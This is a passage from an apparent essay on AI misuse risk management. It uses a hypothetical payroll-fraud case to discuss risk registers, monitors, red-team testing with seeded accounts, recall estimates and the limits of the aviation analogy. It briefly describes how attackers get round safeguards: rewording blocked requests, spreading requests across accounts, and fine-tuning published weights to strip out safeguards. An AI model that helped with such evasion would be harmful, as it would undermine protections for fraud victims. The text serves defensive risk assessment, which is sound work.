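Campos and colleagues suggest that the register list each risk's owner, its level before and after mitigation, its indicators, the state of its mitigations and an action plan. The version below leaves out some of these fields and adds others, including one for assumptions. The last column shows what the developer in the payroll case might have written before the theft.

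| Field | What it records | Entry before the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might do what, how, and with what harm | A small-time fraudster writes scam emails; victims lose modest sums |
| Assumptions | Statements that must be true for the assessment to hold | 1. Fraudsters use the model only to write text. 2. A request that serves a fraud looks like fraud. 3. No user causes losses above $10,000. |
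| Safeguards | Measures in place | Classifier; limit on accounts per payment card |
| Evidence | Tests and cases behind each assumption, and how much to trust them | 500 test requests for scam emails; nothing on assumptions 1 and 3 |
| Owner | The person who has to act | Head of safeguards |
| Indicator | A measurement that should reveal a change | Accounts banned for fraud each quarter |
| Trigger | A value or event that reopens the entry | 80 bans in a quarter |
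| Review date | The latest date for a review if nothing triggers one earlier | Six months after release |

For the threat model, NIST suggests a "threat profile" consisting of the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they could use the model, and how harm would follow.

The assumptions are probably the most useful field, and the easiest to leave out because they seem obvious to the person writing the entry. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who stressed how many assumptions a risk model contains, such as how often attackers try a scenario and how much skill each step takes. The paper describes a system that tracks each assumption with its evidence and a confidence level, so that people can see which ones new information may have overturned.

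The workshop reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model, but participants generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule is not enough on its own. The developer's trigger of 80 bans omits several plausible triggers, including a much more capable model, a novel attack campaign or the failure of a core assumption.

### One case against a written assumption

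In the last week of a quarter, the investigator bans the man who has been stealing from payrolls and writes a one-page case note. The note describes his method, what each safeguard did, and which register entries the case contradicts. Naming the entries takes five minutes, and the investigator can then see who else needs to read the note.

This case contradicts all three assumptions, but the indicator has gone up by only one ban, far short of the trigger, so a developer that waited for a trend would not have acted yet.

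UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars, can deal with single events. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that it ties each safety performance indicator to a claim in the safety case, the structured argument that the product is safe. If the indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false and somebody must find out why. When the threshold is zero, a single event is enough to make the claim false. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, with templates that link safety claims to live metrics.

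A claim can also be false while its indicator looks normal, as happened with the payroll thief. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for instance by looking for losses that no lower-level indicator warned of. By that test, the developer chose its indicator badly as well as misjudging the threat.

One case can refute an assumption only if the assumption is worded strictly enough. If the register had said that fraudsters "mostly" write emails, the payroll thief would not have contradicted it, and the owner would have needed a count to learn whether "mostly" was still true. But an assumption that no user will ever write a scam email would fail every day, so it makes sense to use absolute statements for serious harm and rates for petty fraud.

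The same test applies to more elaborate arguments. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm low. One claim in the argument is that the system can add to this risk only by helping novices along one particular path. A single credible case of an expert getting substantial help towards such harm would undermine that claim, however few experts had tried.

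### Choosing a new safeguard

The head of safeguards owns the entry, so she has to decide what to do. First she asks how many others have used the method. The investigator searches the stored logs for the same pattern and finds five more accounts, which brings the quarter's bans to 40.

She then asks why the classifier failed, and the engineer tells her about the raised threshold. At the old setting, the classifier would have blocked several of the thief's requests and probably stopped him. But it would also have kept blocking honest customers, and a patient thief could have reworded his requests to get past it.

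The team considers three changes:

- **Restore the old threshold.** This is quick but hard on administrators.
- **Add a monitor that reads a week of an account's activity together.** This addresses the splitting of requests directly, and takes two weeks to build.
- **Check the identity of everyone who runs code against outside systems.** This would probably deter many thieves, but also drive away customers.

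She restores the old threshold for two weeks and orders the monitor. She decides against the identity checks for now and records her reason, so that the next person to propose them can see whether it still applies. Campos and colleagues recommend that a risk executive who doesn't own the risk challenge such decisions. This is sensible, since the head of safeguards may also be under pressure to keep customers happy.

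The revised entry describes a thief who breaks into payroll systems. It replaces the failed assumptions with a new one, that the monitor will notice a break-in spread over many requests before the thief reaches the money. Any confirmed payroll theft now reopens the entry. The investigator gets a reply explaining these changes, which should make it easier to ask for the next case note.

### Testing the monitor

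The developer needs to test whether a new safeguard stops the known attack method, whether attackers can simply switch to another, and how much it hinders legitimate users.

For the first two, the developer uses seeded accounts, which testers set up to behave like criminals while attacking only dummy systems. The testers run the same 50 accounts against the old safeguards, with the threshold set where it was during the theft, and against the new safeguards.

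| Seeded accounts | Number | Caught before | Caught with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's method, repeated exactly | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| The same method, spread over several accounts | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Scam emails and other older frauds | 25 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 50 | 10 | 30 |

The first row is encouraging, but its test is the easiest to pass because the engineers built the monitor around that method. NIST suggests a harder test, in which a red team (people who try to defeat the safeguards) has at least as much information about the system as an attacker would. Clymer and colleagues also measure how long each tester needs to get past the safeguards, which shows how much effort the safeguards add for an attacker even when every tester eventually succeeds.

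The developer tests account bans separately, because banning the red team would leave it less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, the developer tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, and another team works out how hard it is to get a new account. The red team continues after release and searches black markets and social media for new methods, as criminals would.

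The second row of the table shows **displacement**, the movement of attackers to whatever the new safeguard doesn't cover. A thief who uses several accounts still has a good chance of succeeding. He might also switch to an older model, which the developer can check in its own logs, or to another company's model, whose logs it usually can't see. So if payroll thefts disappear from its logs, the developer should ask other companies about similar thefts before claiming success.

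The third test concerns honest customers. Suppose that 50,000 of them administer computer systems with the model's help, and that 30 thieves use the original method. The monitor catches 27 of the thieves and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the honest customers, which is 100 people. Even at this low error rate, automatic bans would punish nearly four honest customers for every thief. The head of safeguards therefore decides that the monitor may pause an account until a person has looked at it, but may not ban it. She also tracks how long the pauses last and how many customers complain or leave.

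She deploys the monitor early in the next quarter and lets the engineer raise the classifier's threshold again. The entry stays open because of the 15 accounts that spread the method out.

### Has fraud tripled?

The developer banned 40 accounts for fraud in the quarter when the theft occurred. In the next quarter it bans 120, and the chief executive asks why fraud has tripled.

It may not have. The number of bans depends on how much fraud there is and on how much of it the detectors find. The share they find is called **recall**. The seeded tests put it at 10 out of 50 before the monitor, or 0.2, and at 30 out of 50 afterwards, or 0.6. Dividing the bans by the recall gives an estimate of the total:

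- first quarter: 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 accounts
- second quarter: 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 accounts

Fraud has apparently stayed the same, and the number of accounts that escaped has fallen from 160 to 80, which the chief executive sees as an improvement. But the calculation assumes that every banned account was guilty and that the seeded accounts resemble those of real criminals.

If 30 of the 120 banned customers were innocent, only 90 bans were correct and the estimate falls to 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150. The share of flagged cases that are correct is called **precision**. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) measured the precision of a classifier that sorts AI security incidents into categories and found that it ranged from 13 to 93 per cent, depending on the category.

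*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, corrects for both kinds of error with a standard formula:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With a million accounts, the observed share in the second quarter is 0.012 per cent. When misuse is this rare, even a tiny false-positive rate matters. A rate of 0.003 per cent, or about 30 innocent customers, again gives an estimate of about 150.

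The assumption that the seeded accounts resemble those of real criminals is harder to defend. If every thief has learned to spread the work over several accounts, the monitor catches only 3 in 15, so its real recall is 0.2. The same 120 bans would then imply 600 fraudulent accounts, and fraud really would have tripled. The developer should update its seeded accounts whenever investigators find a new method, and keep running the old set so that results remain comparable.

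The test also uses only fifty accounts, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 120 to 360 fraudulent accounts for the first quarter and 165 to 260 for the second. A moderate rise or fall could easily go unnoticed.

Another approach is to review a random sample of accounts, which doesn't depend on the testers' imagination. But if one account in 5,000 is fraudulent, a reviewer would have to read an average of 5,000 to find one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online platforms that needs less human review. Machine learning helps choose the sample, a language model labels it, and the platform gets daily prevalence estimates with confidence intervals. An AI developer could adapt this system if it checks the labels and its privacy rules allow the sampling.

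Published counts need the same caution. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the American clearinghouse, NCMEC, for January to June 2026. OpenAI had earlier explained that one user or one piece of content can lead to several reports, so the figure is not a number of offenders. According to an article from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, an ambiguous checkbox on NCMEC's form made reports of known abuse images in AI training data look the same as reports of newly generated ones, and the public misjudged the scale of the problem for months.

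*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on the NIST guidance, asks developers to track incidents and to assess how well detection and mitigation work over time. In a quarterly report, this could mean printing the recall, and the size of the test used to measure it, beside the number of bans.

### SaferAI's paired indicators

The head of safeguards still has to decide whether 80 missed accounts are too many. Campos and colleagues offer a way to settle this in advance, using two kinds of indicator:

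- A **key risk indicator** (KRI) measures a source or sign of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill or the growth of AI-assisted cybercrime.
- A **key control indicator** (KCI) measures how well the mitigations work, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month.

The risk indicator and the control indicator each have a threshold, and if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on the hacking test Cybench must have a certain level of security against theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. That limit is the risk tolerance, the level of risk the developer has promised not to exceed. Once a developer has fixed any two of the three values (the two thresholds and the risk tolerance), the third follows.

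In the fraud case, suppose the developer will tolerate 40 missed accounts a quarter. With 200 fraudulent accounts, its recall must be at least 0.8, because 200 × (1 − 0.8) = 40. With 400, it must be at least 0.9. The current recall of 0.6 would meet that limit only if there were 100 or fewer. The developer therefore misses its target even though the monitor has halved the number of missed accounts.

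Under the framework, a developer that cannot meet a required control threshold must pause development. That would be an extreme response to payroll fraud, but the developer could reasonably stop new accounts from running code against outside systems until they pass an identity check. The head of safeguards rejected a broader version of this restriction in the previous quarter and recorded the loss of customers as her reason. She can now weigh that loss against 80 missed accounts and a method that the monitor rarely catches.

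The pairing is valuable because it prevents a developer from relaxing its standard after seeing the result. Its weakness is that a test result can be hard to convert into a level of risk. A developer can estimate how many fraudulent accounts it misses, but for a rare catastrophe somebody has to judge how a test score relates to the probability of harm. Campos and colleagues admit that establishing such links remains challenging.

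Most of their risk indicators also measure what a model can do, which the payroll thief did not change. But they allow for indicators measured after release, such as real incidents found in usage logs, and for thresholds that apply if the earlier risk model was too optimistic. These post-release indicators and thresholds are the ones to build first for handling misuse findings.

Companies still need to improve their control indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 6 per cent in this category. The developer already scored the risk remaining after mitigation on a scale up to 64, and according to the evaluation, the developer could easily have set a limit on that score.

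### What the Oxford comparison adds

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo led by Oxford researchers, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards. Some of the companies have since revised their frameworks, so the details may be out of date.

The frameworks did well at setting concrete triggers. Microsoft, for example, looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and assessed a model in more depth if it found them. The general standards rarely include this step. But the frameworks seldom explained how to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from a test result, or how the company would establish that a mitigation worked. Companies may do some of this internally, according to the memo.

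The standards fill part of this gap. Under ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, an organisation chooses a treatment for a risk, carries it out, evaluates whether it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation must treat the risk further. Annex 19 leaves this return path implicit, and it is why the head of safeguards goes back to identity checks. However, the standards are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

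SaferAI's framework and the Oxford memo, both of which Campos worked on, have much in common, including clear ownership and independent oversight. They differ in emphasis, since SaferAI wants developers to express their risk tolerance in numbers wherever possible, while the memo calls for them to justify whatever criteria they use, qualitative or quantitative. For misuse findings, the memo's approach is easier to adopt now, because a developer can write down why it considers a safeguard sufficient, and what would change that judgment, long before it can put a probability on the harm.

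### Where a small developer could start

A company with ten employees can't run a red team or sample a million accounts. NIST accepts that its practices will vary with a developer's size and resources. These steps need little more than a shared document and a few hours a month:

1. **Write three register entries.** Choose the misuse that seems most likely and the misuse that would do most harm, then add one that another company has already suffered. NIST encourages developers to share threat profiles partly to save one another the work. *RiskLens* (2026) offers a method for judging whether an incident documented elsewhere is relevant to a new product. Its participants appeared to consider a broader range of risks and to use incidents more often to justify their judgements, which is promising but doesn't show that their assessments were more accurate.
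2. **Add one question to the form for banning an account:** "Which assumption does this case contradict?" The answer will usually be "none". Whenever it isn't, the owner of the entry gets a copy that day.
3. **Keep every method that worked.** Repeat each one, in a closed test, before releasing a new model or changing a classifier. A dozen such tests can reveal that an old weakness has returned, though they say little about new ones.
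4. **Let cheap tools search first.** NIST suggests automated scanning followed by human review, which saves the staff's time for the cases that need judgement.
5. **Tell the supplier.** A small company that builds on someone else's model often can't repair the model's safeguards, but the supplier may be able to.

The company can wait to calculate recall estimates and paired thresholds until it has enough cases. Until then, it should avoid drawing conclusions from its number of bans and should ask someone other than the owner to read the three entries twice a year.

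## Where does the comparison with aviation fail?

An AI developer could keep every record that an airline keeps and still find that misuse differs from operational problems such as a late descent. Most published arguments about the comparison concern AI regulation in general, but many also apply to the assurance loop. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage, and wants regulation modelled on the FAA. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model than nuclear weapons, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

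*Beyond Training* compares three existing monitoring regimes with the oversight of AI systems in use and finds that none matches it exactly. The rules against money laundering in banking come closest. Aviation is most useful as a model for reporting incidents, which is only the first part of the loop.

### Attackers adapt

An airline can usually assume that a hazard will stay roughly the same while it measures a new control. Crosswinds, for example, don't change in response to the airline's crosswind limit. An AI developer can't assume this about attackers, because a safeguard that works gives them a reason to look for a way around it. A thief whose request is blocked by a classifier can reword it and try again the next day, so a good result one month is weak evidence that the safeguard will work the next.

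Aviation handles deliberate attacks separately from accidents. Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention covers security, which is protection against hijacking, sabotage and other unlawful interference. Annex 19's definition of an accident excludes injuries "inflicted by other persons", so a passenger stabbed by a hijacker does not count as an accident victim. It may therefore seem odd for AI developers to use the loop for fraud when the industry that developed it doesn't use it for hijacking.

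Separating safety from security has also caused harm. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A control against hijacking had made it harder to stop a pilot from crashing deliberately. In Amendment 2, ICAO adds a note that it is "beneficial to consider the impact on aviation safety" of measures taken in other fields, including security, and vice versa. The note is modest support for combining safety and security, because it is not binding and concerns side effects, not the management of security threats through an SMS.

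Feedback is still useful against an opponent. Annex 17 requires States to keep the threat under constant review and adjust their security programmes to it. Banks use a similar process against money launderers, who also hide and adapt. According to *Beyond Training*, banks check their customers and report suspicious transactions, and the authorities recalibrate the reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in law. The system has grown over thirty years to cover more than 200 jurisdictions, and it copes with evasion across borders only because governments built international bodies to coordinate it. Money laundering continues, so this is evidence that such a loop can be sustained, but not that it stops the crime.

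Aviation's controls also weaken when nobody is attacking them, because people gradually depart from written procedures, which Snook calls practical drift. Attackers make safeguards weaken faster and less predictably. A developer should therefore give each safeguard against misuse an expiry date, after which it assumes the safeguard has failed until a new test shows otherwise. It should also treat a sudden fall in detected misuse as a reason to look for a new method of misuse that it isn't detecting.

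### An SMS without certified aircraft

Before the coastal airline made its first landing, regulators had approved the design of its aircraft, licensed its pilots and certified the company. ICAO says in a note to Annex 19 that compliance with the rules for such approvals "provides the foundation for the implementation of an SMS". The SMS then deals with the risks that remain.

Aviation's safety requirements can be very demanding. The FAA, for example, limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded commercial crash has resulted from a failure of software certified under DO-178, the standard for aviation software. That claim doesn't cover crashes caused by faulty specifications. MCAS, the software in the 737 MAX crashes, apparently did what its specification required, but the specification was flawed. *Establishing AI Risk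 Thresholds*, a comparison of high-risk industries from the Centre for Future Generations, found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in aviation, nuclear energy, food and medicines, and that inspectors check compliance repeatedly. AI companies mostly govern themselves. They define only loosely when they should act and what they should do, and meeting the conditions may not lead to action.

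An AI developer's loop would therefore compare its safeguards with a standard that the developer wrote and can rewrite. This risks normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing has gone wrong yet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) finds that companies' revisions of their scaling policies are consistent with this process, but equally consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. Nobody yet has the evidence to tell which is happening. An airline's inspector has an easier job because an airline can't revise the certification standard for its own aircraft.

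Governments could build a foundation for AI. Amodei proposes mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that failed the tests. His proposal, published in June, went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

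AI developers can't simply adopt aviation's certification methods. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certifiers expect developers to trace every software function to a documented requirement. Engineers don't write a trained model's decisions one by one, so the existing methods aren't enough to certify one. The FAA and EASA are still developing guidance for machine learning in aircraft.

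A May commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators who concentrate on tests before release are making a mistake, because such tests don't measure a system's behaviour and impact in the real world. It points out that the EU's AI Act assesses a high-risk system against an intended purpose defined in advance. This point is especially strong for misuse, since people who misuse a system ignore its intended purpose.

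Without certification, AI developers have more need of evidence from use, but that evidence is also harder to interpret. A developer needs a standard that it can't quietly lower later, though it doesn't need a billion-hour standard to learn that a thief got past its classifier. It could publish its assumptions and thresholds before a release and date every later change, while someone outside the company sets a minimum standard.

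### Baselines that expire

Aircraft types stay in service for decades, which gives manufacturers time to act on early failures, but AI models don't last that long. Boeing first heard of a failed MD-11 bearing 23 years before the crash at Louisville, though it may not have used that time well. Amodei writes that AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. Their uses also change, and a model that could only answer questions may be running other people's software a few months later.

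A developer that replaces its main model every four months could never complete the six-month baseline that the airline used to calculate its triggers. A repair that took five months, as the airline's did, would arrive after the model had been replaced. The developer would also stop accumulating experience of rare events, because it has to start again with each new model.

Annex 19's element on the management of change offers part of an answer. Each new model, tool or large group of customers would count as a change that needs its own risk assessment. This would require many assessments, but a developer can do them more easily than an airline could. It can run the same attacks on the old and new models in one afternoon and compare the results directly, without a historical baseline, whereas an airline cannot fly the same approach with two aircraft in identical weather.

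AI developers can also make repairs more quickly. Airlines had about five years to fit terrain warning systems to their existing aircraft, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can change a classifier for every customer in a day.

Rule-makers have more trouble keeping up. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls for governance at "software speed". A company's internal thresholds could change that quickly, but legislation probably can't. Amendment 2 took seventeen months to go from adoption to application, and the hypothetical developer would have replaced its model four times in that period. Lawmakers would do better to require the loop and leave the numbers to a body that can revise them every few months.

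### Harm that nobody can trace

The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, and fatal accidents have averaged about one a year over the past two decades. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites these figures and accident reports of nearly two hundred pages to argue that AI companies don't take their own problem seriously enough.

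Higgins (2025), a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, views the comparison more favourably. He thinks AI companies could learn from how airlines analyse data from every flight.

Both comparisons depend on being able to count flights and see crashes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* compares AI laboratories with Boeing and NASA, but concedes that AI failures are more diffuse, that the relevant properties are harder to measure, and that it is often unclear whether an oddity is a warning or normal behaviour.

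Misuse is also hard to trace because the harm usually happens outside the developer's system. A fraudster asks a model for a letter, copies it into his own email program and sends it. The victim goes to the police, who find the email but can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. National crime figures won't show how much fraud AI made possible either. If a country records 100,000 online frauds a year and the total normally varies by 5 per cent, an extra 2,000 frauds made possible by AI would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

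On its own platform, though, a developer has good evidence of what users do. *Beyond Training* finds that major providers already count usage per request and trace requests to authenticated accounts. Flight recorders register what the aircraft did, while a developer's logs also contain what the user asked for, which is often better evidence of intent unless the user has disguised it. The developer can find attempts in the logs and estimate their number using the corrections for missed cases described earlier.

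*Beyond Training* suggests learning from medicine how to detect harm outside the platform. Authorities collect reports of adverse reactions to drugs in everyday use, and a regulator can run the system without relying on the manufacturer. One report rarely proves that a drug caused an illness, but an unusual cluster justifies a closer look. Banks and police forces could similarly report suspected uses of AI. Their reports would be harder to trace to a product, because a fraud victim doesn't know which model the fraudster used, whereas a patient usually knows which drug he took.

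A developer can therefore hope to measure attempts on its platform and the performance of its safeguards, but not the total harm its model contributes to. For example, it could honestly claim that its monitor catches 60 per cent of test attacks, but it should be much more cautious about claiming that its model causes little fraud.

### Catastrophes without precursors

An airline can treat unstable approaches as a warning of runway overruns because an aircraft that is too high or too fast can cause both. But an AI developer can learn almost nothing from petty frauds about whether somebody will use a model to design a pathogen. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* compares AI with nuclear technology because failures in either may be catastrophic and irreversible. In that case, lessons learned from the first disaster would come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

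How much warning a developer gets depends on how often attackers fail and how many of the failures it notices. Suppose that serious attempts are independent, that each succeeds with probability p, and that the developer notices a share d of the failures. An attempt fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding up the cases in which none, one, two or more such failures come before the first success gives:

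chance of no warning before the first success = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If the developer notices half of the failures, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 18 per cent |
| 1 in 3 | 50 per cent |

When nearly all attacks fail, the developer will almost certainly see some failed attempts before one succeeds. But a more capable model may raise attackers' chance of success, and the developer would then see fewer failures as warning. The formula also assumes that somebody recognises a failed attempt as an attack, which is optimistic when the request looked like ordinary laboratory work.

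Developers can make up for some of the missing precursors. Expert testers can attempt the dangerous steps under controlled conditions, and investigators can look for people working on one step of a longer plan. The aviation industry also calculates how likely its rarest failures are without waiting for them to happen. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related proposal called "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to demonstrate, before anything has gone wrong, that certain risks stay below preset thresholds.

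These methods all depend on assumptions about what attackers can do, so even one real case is still valuable for correcting those assumptions. But evidence from operations can't be the main protection against a catastrophe that has no milder version. Developers have to rely mostly on testing before release, and they should not do less of it because a year passes without incidents.

### Copies that nobody can ground

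The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. It can also stop air traffic nationwide, and during one such stop, more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours, according to Regroup Playbook. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it at least as fast.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware. The developer can't add a safeguard to that copy, see how its owner uses it or take it back. *Beyond Training* adds that fine-tuning, a further round of training, removes the safeguards inside the model. The paper examined twenty ways of controlling AI systems in use and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Amodei wants governments to be able to have a release "blocked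 or reversed", but they could only block the publication of weights, because it can't be reversed.

Aviation had a milder version of this problem when McDonnell Douglas could only recommend changes to DC-10s it had already sold. But inspectors could have found those aircraft, whereas nobody has a list of the computers that hold a downloaded model.

Three replies deserve some weight:

- **Many people don't run open models at home.** They use a hosting company, which can monitor accounts and filter requests. *Beyond Training* accepts that controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning, but warns that rules aimed only at the largest cloud providers would leave other open-weight use ungoverned.
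- **The developer can delay publication.** If it hosts the model itself for six months first, it can collect misuse findings while it is still able to act on them.
- **The developer can test the model as attackers will use it.** Before publication, testers can train the safeguards away and assess what remains. If the result is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private.

The last two are good practice, but both take effect before publication. After publication, a finding can improve the next model or help others defend themselves, but it can't change a control in existing copies, so the objection holds for those copies.

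Open models also limit what safeguards can achieve for developers that publish nothing. The payroll thief could switch to an open model as soon as one is good enough for his purpose. The Malian surveillance platform similarly ran on local models that no ban could reach. A safeguard on a hosted model is therefore most useful while open models can't do the same job. Stolen weights would create the same problem, which is a good reason for developers to protect theirs, as Amodei demands.

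### Do developers need each other to be trusted?

A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, so airlines have a reason to prevent each other's accidents. Higgins observes that they don't advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. Duranton and Lyon (2025) credit rigorous safety protocols with winning aviation the public's trust, and urge AI companies to find and fix critical vulnerabilities before they cause harm.

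AI developers may have a weaker commercial incentive than airlines to prevent harm, because the victims of AI misuse are often strangers to the developer, whereas an airline's customers are on the aircraft when it crashes. The small firms that lost their payrolls may never have bought anything from the developer. Its customers have little reason to leave over a theft from somebody else, but they may well leave if a stricter classifier keeps blocking their work. Without intervention, the market could reward the developer with the weaker safeguards.

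AI companies also disagree in public about whether safety proposals serve the public or the company that makes them. Axios expected critics of Amodei's plan to accuse Anthropic of wanting to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. The investor David Sacks has since accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain level of revenue or training spending.

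If that is right, it weakens the charge of self-interest. But the exemptions leave a gap, because people can also misuse a small company's model. Annex 19 lets an SMS vary with the organisation's size, but even a small international airline must have one.

There is some evidence of a shared interest. Regroup Playbook reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI development. Some companies have given independent evaluators the same access as staff. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* judges the AI safety community to be substantially more self-aware about these risks than NASA or Boeing were at comparable stages. But the letter is stronger evidence of employees' fears than of what their employers will fund, and people who are aware of the risks may still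 not act on them.

Aviation never relied on goodwill alone, though. Regulators supplied much of the pressure, and Boeing's deal with Southwest over pilot training shows how easily a commercial interest can work against a shared one. The law could also give AI developers a financial motive to prevent harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes scholars' interest in nuclear liability rules, which often make the operator responsible for damage, cap its liability and require insurance or a government guarantee. A similar rule would make an AI developer liable for a stranger's loss, at least when somebody could trace the loss to its model.

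### Which objections defeat the loop?

Only the objection about published weights shows that the loop cannot work, and it applies only to copies outside the developer's control. Four other objections require a different design, and two concern limits on what the loop can achieve.

| Effect | Objection | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Defeats the loop | Nobody can recall published weights | The decision to publish has to be right the first time |
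| Changes its design | Attackers adapt | Safeguards expire unless a new test renews them |
| Changes its design | AI has no certified foundation | Outsiders set a minimum standard |
| Changes its design | Models change within months | Old and new models face the same attacks side by side |
| Changes its design | Developers may lack a shared interest in trust | Law and liability supply the motive |
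| Limits its scope | Much harm is untraceable | Developers make claims about safeguards, not total harm |
| Limits its scope | The worst misuse may have no precursors | Tests before release come first |

This classification could change within a few years. If open models catch up with hosted ones, more misuse will involve models that the loop doesn't cover. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, perhaps relatively soon. The lack of precursors would then be a much more serious objection, because a single failure could do so much harm that no later correction would justify it.
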